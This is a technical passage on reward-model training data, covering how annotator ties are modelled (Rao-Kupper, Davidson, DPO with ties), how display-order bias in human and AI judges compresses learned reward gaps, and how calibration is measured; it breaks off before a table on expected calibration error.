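An annotator may tie two answers because they seem equally good, because the annotator misses a real but small difference, or because putting two long answers in the same column is quicker than rereading both.

A tie can also mean that two answers' faults are hard to compare, though the difference in quality could still be large. InstructGPT's instructions for its final evaluations include the case of two answers that are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Contractors were to rank the one more likely to hurt a user lower, and to mark a tie if they couldn't tell which that was.

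The ranking screen may also have forced some ties. The published screenshot shows five columns, and if contractors had to sort nine answers into only those five, at least four of the 36 pairs were tied.

The best evidence on when people declare ties comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer or a draw. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets from the site, in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were about 37% more likely on the questions that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Draws were almost equally likely whether the two models' overall ratings were close or far apart. When the researchers stopped updating the ratings after draws, predictions of later votes improved by 0.5% to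 3% on average, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not produce this improvement.

These results are a reason to ignore draws when rating language models, but they don't carry over directly to reward models. A strong and a weak language model can both answer an easy question correctly. The resulting draw is an accurate label for the two answers, even though it provides little information about which model is stronger. A reward model scores answers, so it could learn from that draw.

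### What developers do with ties

InstructGPT's developers dropped ties from training. A few months earlier, OpenAI had treated them differently in WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web. As Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT*, labellers could call two answers equally good, and the reward model trained on each tie as a 50% preference. For a reward gap g, such a tie adds

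−½ ln σ(g) − ½ ln σ(−g)

to the loss. This is smallest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and it rises to 1.13 for a gap of 2 in either direction, so training pulls the two scores together. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard used the same half-and-half rule, according to Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*.

Many later recipes drop both ties and near-ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who kept only pairs in which the chosen answer was rated better or significantly better and discarded pairs of similar answers. CantoneseLLM v2's minimum score difference of 1.0 has the same effect.

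When a language model is the judge, the share of ties depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In the dataset of arguments used in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people labelled 14% to 18% of comparisons as ties, depending on the aspect of quality. Mistral-7B labelled 92% as ties when prompted to reason step by step, while larger models labelled fewer. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), which used arena votes, GPT-4.1 labelled only 4.25% of single-turn questions as ties. When a judge rarely declares ties, its verdicts on close pairs enter the training data as ordinary wins.

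### A threshold or a geometric mean

Statisticians use two main extensions of Bradley-Terry that allow ties. Let a and b be the exponentials of the rewards for answers A and B, so that a/b is the true odds of A over B.

The *Rao-Kupper model*, from 1967, assumes a threshold. The annotator forms a noisy impression of each answer and names a winner only if the impressions differ by more than ln θ. This gives

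P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(b + θa)].

With θ = 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The *Davidson model*, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths. The three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio

A wins : B wins : tie = a : b : δ√(ab).

Among the comparisons that have a winner, A wins with probability a/(a + b), exactly as in Bradley-Terry.

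Suppose the true odds of A over B are 2 to 1. With θ = 2 and δ = 1, both models predict that two equally good answers tie a third of the time, which makes the models easy to compare.

| | Rao-Kupper, θ = 2 | Davidson, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| B wins | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| Tie | 30.0% | 32.0% |
| Odds of A over B if ties are dropped | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Odds of A over B if ties are split | 1.86 | 1.59 |

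Splitting ties shrinks the reward gap in both models, from 0.69 to 0.62 under Rao-Kupper and to 0.46 under Davidson, because it adds the same number of wins to each side. Dropping ties leaves the gap unchanged under Davidson but inflates it to 0.92 under Rao-Kupper. Without Rao-Kupper's tie threshold, A would win 66.7% of comparisons and B 33.3%. The threshold turns a quarter of A's wins into ties but 40% of B's, because the weaker answer's wins are more often narrow. A recipe that keeps only pairs with a minimum score difference also applies a threshold, so it should inflate gaps in the same way if the judge's scores are noisy.

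None of these treatments changes the order of the two answers, and the scale error can be fairly uniform across reward gaps of different sizes. Under the Davidson model with δ = 1, splitting ties shrinks the reward gap by about a third whether the true odds are 2 to 1 or 10 to 1. Tuning the penalty coefficient in reinforcement learning would therefore correct most of the error.

Dropping ties is also harmless if annotators declare them only to save effort and do so equally often for every pair. If they declare ties on 30% of pairs, dropping the ties leaves the odds at 2 to 1, while splitting them reduces the odds to 1.61 to 1.

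Picking the winner of a tie at random gives the same odds on average as splitting the tie, but it adds noise. In both examples, it raises the variance of a single comparison by about half, which reduces precision as much as discarding a third of the comparisons would.

### Removing the tie button

Many datasets contain no ties because annotators had to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, argue that such data compress the rewards as well. They assume that annotators follow Rao-Kupper and pick either answer with equal probability when they would have declared a tie, which gives the same result as splitting ties. They prove that the learned reward gap is smaller than the true one by at most ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5.

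The argument assumes that annotators have no preference at all below the threshold. In the Rao-Kupper model, however, A still makes the better impression in 56% of tied comparisons. If annotators can act on that slight difference when they have to choose, their choices follow Bradley-Terry, with the correct odds of 2 to 1. A developer could check whether they can by letting annotators declare ties and then asking them to choose anyway. If different annotators tend to choose the same answer in a tied pair, they are not choosing at random, although they could also share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

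### Which model fits

It is hard to tell from wins and losses alone whether dropping ties has inflated the rewards. Suppose answers A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and annotators follow Rao-Kupper with θ = 2. After the developer drops the ties, the odds are 2.5 for A over B, 2.5 for B over C and 6 for A over C. From the first two odds, Bradley-Terry would predict 6.25 for A over C, so it fits the inflated odds closely.

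The tie rate for unequal answers distinguishes the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models better than the tie rate for equal answers. Rao-Kupper with θ = 2 and Davidson with δ = 1 both predict 33% ties when the answers are equal. If A beats B 17.5 times for each loss, Rao-Kupper predicts 12% ties and Davidson predicts 18%.

Real tie rates may not follow either formula closely. When Ameli and colleagues fitted both formulas to Chatbot Arena votes with a single tie parameter, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. They then let the tie parameter vary between pairs by combining a separate contribution from each language model. This reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude and also improved the fit to wins and losses. Tie rates in these votes depended on which models were compared as well as on the gap in strength between them. A reward model may also need a tie parameter that varies with the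 prompt, since easy questions produce more ties.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a different formula. An AI judge lists the features on which two items differ and names the stronger item on each. The judge is less likely to mention a feature when the items are close on it. When it does mention the feature, its choice follows a logistic formula. Apart from an effect of display order, dropping the unmentioned cases would therefore leave the odds correct, as under Davidson.

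### Tied groups in a ranking

Ties in a ranking affect more than the tied pair. If an annotator ranks A and B equally and both above C, dropping the tie leaves two pairs, A over C and B over C.

If annotators only pick out the worst of three answers and leave the other two tied to save effort, the kept pairs all compare a better answer with the worst one, which inflates the reward gaps. The exact Plackett-Luce likelihood avoids this, as it does for other partial rankings. It takes little compute here because nine answers in four groups of two and one group of one allow only 16 orders.

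If annotators instead group answers because they seem equally good, the grouping itself is evidence about the rewards. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend Davidson's formula to cover this case. When choosing from a list, the annotator can name one winner or several tied winners. The probability of a particular group of t winners is proportional to

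δ(t) × (product of their weights)^(1/t)

where δ(1) = 1 and the other δ's set how common ties of each size are. Three answers give seven possible outcomes: three single winners, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. To produce a ranking, the annotator sets the winners aside and chooses again from the rest. Even with nine answers, the first choice has only 511 possible outcomes, so a program can compute the probabilities exactly. The statistical software package PlackettLuce handles tied rankings this way.

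Fitting the model to single choices requires only the number of ties of each size and each answer's win count, where a two-way tie counts as half a win and a three-way tie as a third. For pairs, splitting ties produces the same win counts. But in Davidson's model, some of the half-wins are expected to come from ties, while in Bradley-Terry they count as evidence that annotators often reverse the order. If every pair of answers is compared equally often, both fits rank the answers in the same order and differ only in scale.

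The table shows the gaps that all-pairs breaking produces when annotators rank the three earlier answers, with weights of 4, 2 and 1, according to the Davidson-Luce model with every δ equal to 1.

| Treatment of ties | Gap A to B | Gap B to C |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Dropped | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Split | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Dropping ties doesn't distort rewards learned from separate pairs under the Davidson model, but here it compresses both reward gaps. Annotators put A and C together above B only √2 times as often as they put B and C together above A, so the A-B pairs from these labels have odds of 1.41 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. If the same labels come from annotators who only pick out the worst answer, the odds are 2.73 to 1. The same labels can therefore compress or inflate the reward gaps, depending on why annotators group the answers.

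### Training DPO on simulated ties

The first experiments with these models in language-model training appeared in 2024. Neither used ties declared by people.

Chen and colleagues put the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas into the DPO loss and tested them on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 outputs per sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst outputs as a clear pair, and the two different outputs with the closest scores as a tie. For summarisation, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO on human comparisons, then, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest gap in learned reward as a tie. They set the tie parameters so that equally good answers would tie half the time.

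Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner, made the trained models worse. Models trained with either tie formula did about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO without ties, and stayed closer to the starting model.

The effect on reward gaps is more directly relevant to converting rankings into pairs. The table shows results for Chinese-English translation at the weakest of the three penalty settings in the paper's comparison. Gaps are means with standard deviations, and accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the Rao-Kupper formula correctly classified as clear preferences or ties.

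| Training | Gap, clear pairs | Gap, tied pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 60.1% |
| DPO, ties added as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 67.0% |
| DPO with Rao-Kupper ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 73.1% |

After training on clear pairs alone, the model strongly preferred one answer in most tied pairs, with predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1. Pairing the best of 32 candidates with the worst probably contributed, because it leaves few reversals to limit the score gaps. Even ordinary DPO learned much smaller gaps once the data included ties. The tie formula's main additional benefit was keeping the scores of tied answers close together.

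Liu and colleagues used language models to label ties in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of more than 160,000 human comparisons without ties. Llama 3 labelled 847 ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. Because these were so few, the researchers trained on smaller datasets with varying shares of ties. With either set of labels, the Rao-Kupper version of DPO won more often against ordinary DPO as the share of ties grew, and it won clearly more than half the time when all the training pairs were ties. This last result mostly shows that ordinary DPO learns badly when winners are arbitrary, and few real datasets would contain only ties.

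They also tried to correct the compression in data without ties. A very small model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4%, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat ordinary DPO in 54% to 56% of decided comparisons. But the algorithm as printed seems to have a sign reversed. It enlarges the reward gap before passing it to the logistic loss, which makes the best-fitting gap smaller. In the 2-to-1 example, the learned odds would fall from 1.86 to 1.74 instead of returning to 2. The accuracy gain also doesn't show that the correction works, because stretching or shrinking gaps without changing their signs doesn't change which answer a fully fitted model prefers. The gain more likely comes from how the adjusted loss affected a single pass of training.

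### Ties made on purpose

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes deliberately adding ties to the training data. This method, *tie training*, is meant to stop models from learning to reward features that merely accompany good answers, such as length. The developer collects pairs of equally good answers that differ in such features, picks the winner of each pair at random, and trains on the results. If the longer answer wins half the time, those pairs do not train the model to reward length.

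Choosing winners at random for these tied pairs doesn't shrink any reward differences, because the true difference is zero. Dropping the ties would remove the evidence that length doesn't matter. More ordinary comparisons would not replace that evidence, because according to the theory, a model trained on them relies on the misleading features even with unlimited data.

A tie has no effect on training if the model already gives both options equal rewards. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes training a first model without ties, then selecting the ties to which it assigns the largest reward gaps. The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two artificial tasks. In one, the model chose between hotels whose quality depended on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the building's age, were correlated with quality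 in training, but the correlation was reversed in the test. In the other task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 selected ties, accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 ties chosen at random.

The researchers made these ties by editing one answer, for example by removing its emojis, so they knew that quality stayed the same. Ties declared by annotators don't guarantee equal quality. A participant in the discussion of *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better* (2026) concedes that if developers can judge equality only by how good answers look on careful inspection, tie training can't correct for flaws that inspection misses. It can still reduce the model's reliance on features that fool only a hasty reader. Ties that annotators declare to save effort lack this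 benefit, and training on them as equal could teach the reward model to ignore differences that a careful reader would notice.

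## How display order enters every pair

An annotator who ranks four answers sees them in some order. If appearing first helps an answer, the advantage carries over to every pair that includes it when a developer later splits the ranking into pairs. When an answer's place on the screen changes how people judge it, the effect is called *position bias*.

### What searchers look at and what they click

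Search-engine researchers encountered position bias long before anyone trained a reward model on chatbot answers. A click on a ranked list of search results is some evidence of a preference, but people mostly click near the top.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker to record where 34 Cornell students looked as they used Google to answer ten questions. In a second phase with 22 students, some saw Google's results unchanged, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order, and none suspected any manipulation.

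The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first one much more. That alone doesn't prove a bias, because Google usually puts the better result first. The swapped pages help test for bias because they often put the better result second. The table combines the unchanged and swapped pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. Separate judges decided which of the two looked more relevant.

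| Judges' verdict | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Relevance clearly mattered, but even when the second result was more relevant, the first got 15 of the 24 clicks. A longer account of the experiment, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), suggests that the students trusted Google to put good results first, and calls the effect *trust bias*. Some of the effect may instead come from students not looking at the second result. In the first phase, students who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time.

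The students considered relevance as well as position. On reversed pages, the average position of the clicked result moved from 2.7 to 4.0, so they went further down to find something good. But they settled for somewhat less relevant results than students who saw the normal page.

### Making pairs out of clicks

Joachims and his co-authors turned clicks into training data with a rule they call "click > skip above". If a user clicks the third result but not the second, the rule ranks the third above the second. A user who clicks results 1, 3 and 5 produces three pairs: 3 over 2, 5 over 2 and 5 over 4. The rule relies on people reading from the top down. When the students clicked the third result, they had already looked at the second 83% of the time.

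These pairs agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time in the first phase, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Accuracy stayed at about 80% on swapped pages and 83% on reversed ones.

Another rule pairs a clicked result with the unclicked one just below it. Its agreement was slightly higher at first, at 84.1%, but only 70% on reversed pages. Joachims and colleagues calculate that this rule would reach 62.4% agreement on normal pages even if a user always clicked the first link without reading anything. Pairs that agree with the displayed order can therefore look accurate even when they reflect no judgment.

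"Click > skip above" avoids that problem, but *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that it only produces preferences that go against the displayed order. Suppose result A always appears above result B, and 90% of users prefer A. Those users click A, which produces no pair. The other 10% skip A and click B, so every recorded pair favours B. Each pair accurately records a user's preference, but a ranker trained on them would put B first. CantoneseLLM v2's length filter has the same fault, since in both cases whether a pair enters the data depends on which item won.

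### Weighting clicks by the chance that anyone looked

The 2016 paper's solution starts from an *examination model*. A user clicks a result only after looking at it, and the chance of looking depends only on its position:

P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(user finds the result relevant).

The first factor is the *propensity*. A developer who knows it can remove the bias by dividing each click by its propensity, a method called *inverse propensity weighting*. Suppose result A is in first place, where everyone looks, and suits 30% of users. Result B is in fourth place, where a quarter of users look, and suits 60%. In 1,000 searches, A gets 300 clicks and B gets 150. B's propensity is 0.25, so each of its clicks counts as 1/0.25 = 4. This raises B's total to 600, twice A's, which is correct because B suits twice as many users.

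The researchers estimated the propensities in a small experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. The former top result's click rate in its new position, divided by its click rate at the top, estimates how often people look at that position relative to the top. The lowest estimate was about 0.12. A ranker trained on the weighted clicks then beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker with real users.

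In simulations, a ranker trained on unweighted clicks barely improved as the data grew, because more clicks did not reduce the bias. The weighted version kept improving and approached the performance of a ranker trained on complete relevance ratings. With few clicks, though, the unweighted version did better, because a few heavily weighted clicks made the weighted version's estimate noisy. Setting low propensities too high did little harm, but setting them too low could make the results much worse.

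### An annotator who ranks everything

Inverse propensity weighting makes up for missing judgments in search, where a searcher may never see the eighth result. In preference annotation, someone who ranks nine answers has to place all of them, and InstructGPT's contractors even rated each answer on its own before ranking them. The propensity is therefore 1 in every slot, so dividing by it changes nothing and can't correct judgments that the display has altered.

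An answer's position could still affect how annotators judge it. They might take the first answer as the standard for the rest, or tire and skim the last few. The closest parallel in search is trust bias, in which users favor the top results because they trust the search engine's ranking. Annotators have less reason for this bias because the answers they see are shuffled.

The judges in the Google study ranked everything on the screen. They saw about ten search results at a time, in random order, and had to give each one a value. When they ranked larger sets that combined results from several searches, their agreement fell from 89.5% to 82.5%. Joachims and colleagues suspect that the larger sets and a less concise task caused the drop. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but it doesn't show whether fatigue favored any display position. Search results also take far less time to read than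 a chatbot's answers.

### One bonus, many pairs

The simplest model of a slot effect adds a bonus to the annotator's impression:

u(i) = r(i) + bonus of the slot + noise.

Suppose four answers are equally good and the first slot has a bonus of 0.5. The answer in that slot has a Plackett-Luce weight of e^0.5, or 1.65, and the others have weights of 1. Annotators rank it first 35.5% of the time instead of 25%, and it wins each of its three pairs 62% of the time instead of 50%.

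All-pairs breaking preserves the bonus, so the learned reward of the answer in the first slot is 0.5 higher than the others'. The listwise loss gives the same result because rankings from a single display still follow the Plackett-Luce model, with the bonus added to one reward. Pairing the best answer with the worst nearly doubles the error, because the answer in the first slot then wins 73% of its pairs, which gives it a learned advantage of 0.98.

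More pairs from the same display don't average out the position bonus. In a list of nine equally good answers, the first appears in eight pairs and wins each of them 62% of the time. More annotators don't help either if they all see the same order. The first answer's estimated advantage converges to 0.5 instead of 0, and the error bars around 0.5 shrink as annotators are added.

The damage depends on how the developer chooses the display order. A reward model receives the text of an answer but not its slot. If an annotation tool always lists the newest language model's answer first, the reward model can learn the first-slot bonus as a preference for the newest model's style. If the tool instead always lists C first, the weakest of the three answers with weights of 4, 2 and 1, a bonus of 0.5 shrinks the reward gap between B and C from 0.69 to 0.19, and a bonus above 0.69 puts C's reward above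 B's.

When display order is random, each ranking still favours the answer shown first, but these errors benefit different sources on different prompts, so no source gains on average. The errors still distort the scale of the learned rewards.

### Why random order shrinks the gaps

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out this error for AI judges that compare two answers. Let the better answer lead by a true gap of g, and let the first slot have a bonus of b. The better answer wins with probability σ(g + b) when it comes first and σ(g − b) when it comes second. With a random order, its overall win rate is

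m = ½ × [σ(g + b) + σ(g − b)].

For equally good answers, g is 0 and m is exactly ½, so the average is fair. But m rises more slowly with g than it would without the bonus. The slope of the logistic function, σ(z) × (1 − σ(z)), is largest at z = 0, where it is ¼. The bonus moves z from 0 to b in one display order and to −b in the other, where the curve is flatter.

The slope is easier to interpret in terms of D, the judge's *net first-slot preference*. Given two equally good answers, D is the probability of choosing the first minus the probability of choosing the second. Then σ(b) = (1 + D)/2, and the slope of m at g = 0 is

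(1 + D)/2 × (1 − D)/2 = (1 − D²)/4.

Without the bonus it would be ¼. For answers of nearly equal quality, the learned gap is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − D².

A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so only 36% of the gap remains. The gap shrinks because comparisons decided by the slot give each answer the same number of wins across the two orders, just as split ties do. Small biases have little effect because D is squared. A bonus of 0.5, for example, gives a D of 0.24 and leaves 94% of the gap.

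When the bias is strong, small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones. With D at 0.8, a true gap of 0.69 shrinks to 37% of its size, while a gap of 2.77 shrinks to 54%. The larger gap is better preserved because a large difference in quality can outweigh the effect of display position, which a small difference rarely does.

The formula also requires each pair of answers to appear equally often in both orders. Liu and colleagues give an example with a bonus of 1 and true gaps between 0 and 1. If the better answer comes first in 40% of comparisons, the fitted gaps are 53% of the true ones, compared with 80% for an even split and 108% if it comes first in 60%. Balancing the order over the whole dataset isn't enough, because if a tool lists one model's answers first on easy prompts and last on hard ones, the totals can be equal while every pair is unbalanced.

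### Longer lists

The same reasoning applies to rankings. When a ranking is broken into all its pairs, each pair's odds depend only on the slots of its two answers, so the share of a small gap that survives is 1 minus the average of D² over all pairs of slots. The table compares a strong bonus for the first slot alone with a bonus that falls by 0.5 from each slot to the next.

| Answers in random order | First slot only, D = 0.8 | Steady fall of 0.5 per slot |
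|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 94% |
| 4 | 68% | 83% |
| 9 | 86% | 57% |

Longer lists dilute a preference for the first slot, because most pairs don't include it, but they worsen the effect of a bonus that declines steadily down the list, because many pairs then contain answers from distant slots. A developer who wants to know whether long lists are safe therefore needs to measure the bonus at every slot, since measuring only the first could mislead.

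### The test on AI judges

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on published verdicts from AI judges. Their model gives each judge a *sensitivity*, which measures how strongly its choices respond to a difference in quality. A judge with half the sensitivity produces gaps half as large, so compression appears as low sensitivity.

The main test used 18 judges and 990 questions. On 594 questions, the researchers estimated each judge's slot bonus and the quality of the language models that wrote the answers. On another 198, they estimated the judges' sensitivities twice, first ignoring position and then including the bonus. They could compute the ratio of the first estimate to the second for 15 judges, and it closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the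 fit included its bonus.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. With balanced orders and small gaps, both estimates depend on the verdicts through the same sum, so their ratio is close to 1 − D² whether or not a constant bonus describes the judge well. Most of the agreement therefore follows from the algebra, though the test confirms that the compression is large for real judges.

Predicting held-out verdicts is a better check, and including position lowered the loss on them by 14% to 23% across four datasets. This shows that the judges do have slot preferences, although a model can gain a lot on this test just by predicting which slot will win. Predicting human votes is more relevant to reward training. When the researchers did this with the fitted quality scores, including position lowered the loss only from 0.569 to 0.560. It also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 at the top of one six-model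 ranking, which matches the human votes.

Including the bonus corrects the scale but doesn't recover the information lost to the bias. When two answers are close in quality, a comparison by a judge with a D of 0.8 carries 36% of the usual information about the quality gap, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons for the same precision. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on pairs shown in both orders. Its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the correction.

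### Asking twice

To deal with position bias, many developers show an AI judge each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. This removes any advantage for one source but not the compression, because the average is the same m as before. In the OSCAR data, the median judge's sensitivity after averaging was 93% of its position-adjusted value. It was 71% for gemma-3n-E4B and 54% for Llama-4-Scout.

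A developer could instead keep only the pairs on which both verdicts agree. If the two verdicts are independent given the answers, the odds that the better answer wins both times are

e^(g + b) × e^(g − b) = e^(2g).

The bonus cancels out, but the learned gap is twice the true one. If the true odds are 2 to 1, they become 4 to 1 in the kept pairs. This doubling doesn't depend on the size of the bias, so in theory a developer could correct it by halving the gaps. But this assumes independent verdicts, which a judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time would not provide.

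The cleaner solution is to put the slot into the training loss. For each pair, the loss becomes

−ln σ(r(w) − r(l) + b(w) − b(l))

where b(w) and b(l) are the bonuses of the slots that held the preferred and the rejected answer. Training estimates the bonuses along with the rewards, and the developer leaves them out when scoring new answers. A list of nine needs only eight extra parameters, since one slot can serve as the zero point. The same bonuses can be added to the rewards in a listwise loss.

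The bonus an answer gets from being shown first can be estimated only if the dataset records the display order. The usual format, with one preferred and one rejected answer per pair, discards it. Liu and colleagues note that relabelling the preferred answer as the first one in their own data would erase the information needed to estimate the bonus. The order must also vary, because if answers from one source always appear first, no method can separate their quality from the bonus.

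Judges also need separate bonuses if their preferences differ. Suppose half favour the first slot and half favour the last equally strongly. A single shared bonus would be near zero, but the gaps would still shrink because D² is positive in both groups.

### Right error bars around a wrong value

OSCAR's confidence intervals account for dependence among verdicts on the same prompt by applying the correction Cattelan describes to prompts instead of judges. The simulations that test the intervals separate two easily confused errors. They include eight language models, five judges with position, length and model-family biases, and verdicts correlated within each prompt.

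| Fit | Error bars | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Biases included | By prompt | 94.4–95.2% |
| Biases included | Verdicts treated as independent | 82.8–84.1% |
| Biases ignored | By prompt | 55.3%, falling to 36.3% |

The last row gets worse as the number of verdicts grows from 1,000 to 10,000, because the intervals narrow around a biased estimate. Correcting for dependence therefore does not remove the need to model the display.

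### How large are the effects?

Most recent measurements of position bias come from AI judges that compare two answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from 2026, reports that the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. A constant bonus for the answer in the favored position would produce this pattern. With a bonus of 1, moving an answer into that position raises its chance of winning from 27% to 73% if the two are equally good, but only from 88% to 98% if it leads by 3.

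*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four AI judges 1,200 pairs each, in both orders, and made them choose a winner. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same slot both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. These figures overstate position bias because they include noise. A judge that tossed a fair coin would choose the same slot twice in half of all pairs without favouring either slot.

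The direction of the bias varies too. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) shuffled the five score options in a grading rubric so that each score appeared equally often in each position. When grading summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 28% of the time and Gemma-3-27B chose the last one 31% of the time, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge. The options were scores rather than competing answers, so the result may not carry over to rankings, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume every judge favours the first position.

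For longer lists, the effect can be small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), AI judges produced 15,000 rankings of five answers, and the answer in each display slot was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time. If the answers were equally good, the slot bonuses would differ by no more than about 0.22, which would shrink the learned reward gaps by about 1% if the display order was random. If the answers differed in quality, the bonuses could be larger, because a modest bonus rarely lifts a bad answer to the top.

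Pairwise preferences can still be unstable when items in every position are ranked first equally often. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) gave language models the same lists of recommended items in different orders and compared the pairwise preferences implied by the resulting rankings. The preferences could change with the input order, and equalizing how often each position gained exposure was not enough to make them consistent. A developer who splits an AI judge's rankings into pairs should therefore check the pairs themselves under several orders.

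There is much less evidence about people. In the Google study, students who clicked one of two equally relevant results chose the first one in 20 of 24 cases, which gives a D of 0.67 and would leave 56% of a small gap. But the sample was a few students who were free to ignore the second result and had reason to trust the order, so it is weak evidence about paid annotators who have to rank every answer. The judges' agreement rates don't separate slot effects from ordinary disagreement.

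Developers could measure the effect in their own data without extra annotation, as long as their annotation tool saved the order in which it displayed the answers. If that order is random and doesn't affect the rankings, every slot in a list of four should have an average rank of 2.5. With equally good answers, a bonus of 0.5 for the first slot would move its average to 2.13, a difference of about ten standard errors in 1,000 rankings.

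## What the distortions do to calibration

Most of the distortions described so far change the gaps between answers' rewards but not their order, so they affect a reward model's calibration but not its accuracy. A reward model is calibrated for pairs if the answers it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage.

### Pairs, first choices and full rankings

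A reward model also implies probabilities for longer rankings, through the Plackett-Luce formula, and it can be right about pairs while being wrong about the rest. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, separate these predictions. *Full-ranking calibration* looks at all the prompts for which a model predicts the same distribution p over rankings, and requires every ranking to occur as often as predicted:

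P(ranking, given that the model predicts p) = p(ranking).

*Sub-ranking calibration* requires the same for the order of any k answers, regardless of where the others rank. With k = 2, this is calibration for pairs. *Top-k calibration* concerns the answers in the first k places, so with k = 1 it concerns how often each answer comes first.

A model calibrated for full rankings is also calibrated for pairs and for first places, but calibration for either of those doesn't imply calibration for the other or for full rankings. Suppose, in an example adapted from the paper, that annotators produce all six rankings of answers A, B, and C equally often. One model gives A, B, C and C, B, A a probability of 1/3 each and the other four rankings 1/12 each. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but it predicts that A comes first 42% of the time instead of 33%. Another model gives 1/3 each to A, B,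 C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. It correctly predicts that each answer comes first a third of the time, but it predicts that A beats B 67% of the time instead of 50%.

No single set of Plackett-Luce rewards produces either of these predictions. For a reward model, the conflict appears when annotators' rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce, as in the population where 60% of people prefer the near-duplicates y1 and y2 and 40% prefer y3. The table gives the probabilities implied by the rewards each method learned from that population.

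| | y3 beats y1 | y3 comes first of three |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 40% | 40% |
| All pairs | 40% | 25% |
| Best-of-three softmax | 57% | 40% |
| Plackett-Luce on full rankings | 33% | 20% |

All-pairs breaking gives calibrated pairwise probabilities, the softmax gives calibrated first-choice probabilities, and the Plackett-Luce fit gives neither. A developer who wants both from such annotators needs a richer model than one score per answer. Pairwise data alone would not be enough to train it because, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, such data can't show how often people would put each answer first in a larger set.

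### Sorting predictions into bins

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). A program sorts the predictions into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted outcome occurred:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

Take the three answers with weights of 4, 2 and 1, and a reward model trained only on the best and worst answer of each ranking. It learned gaps of 1.20 and 0.88 instead of 0.69 and 0.69. If new annotators compare each of the three pairs equally often, the bins look like this:

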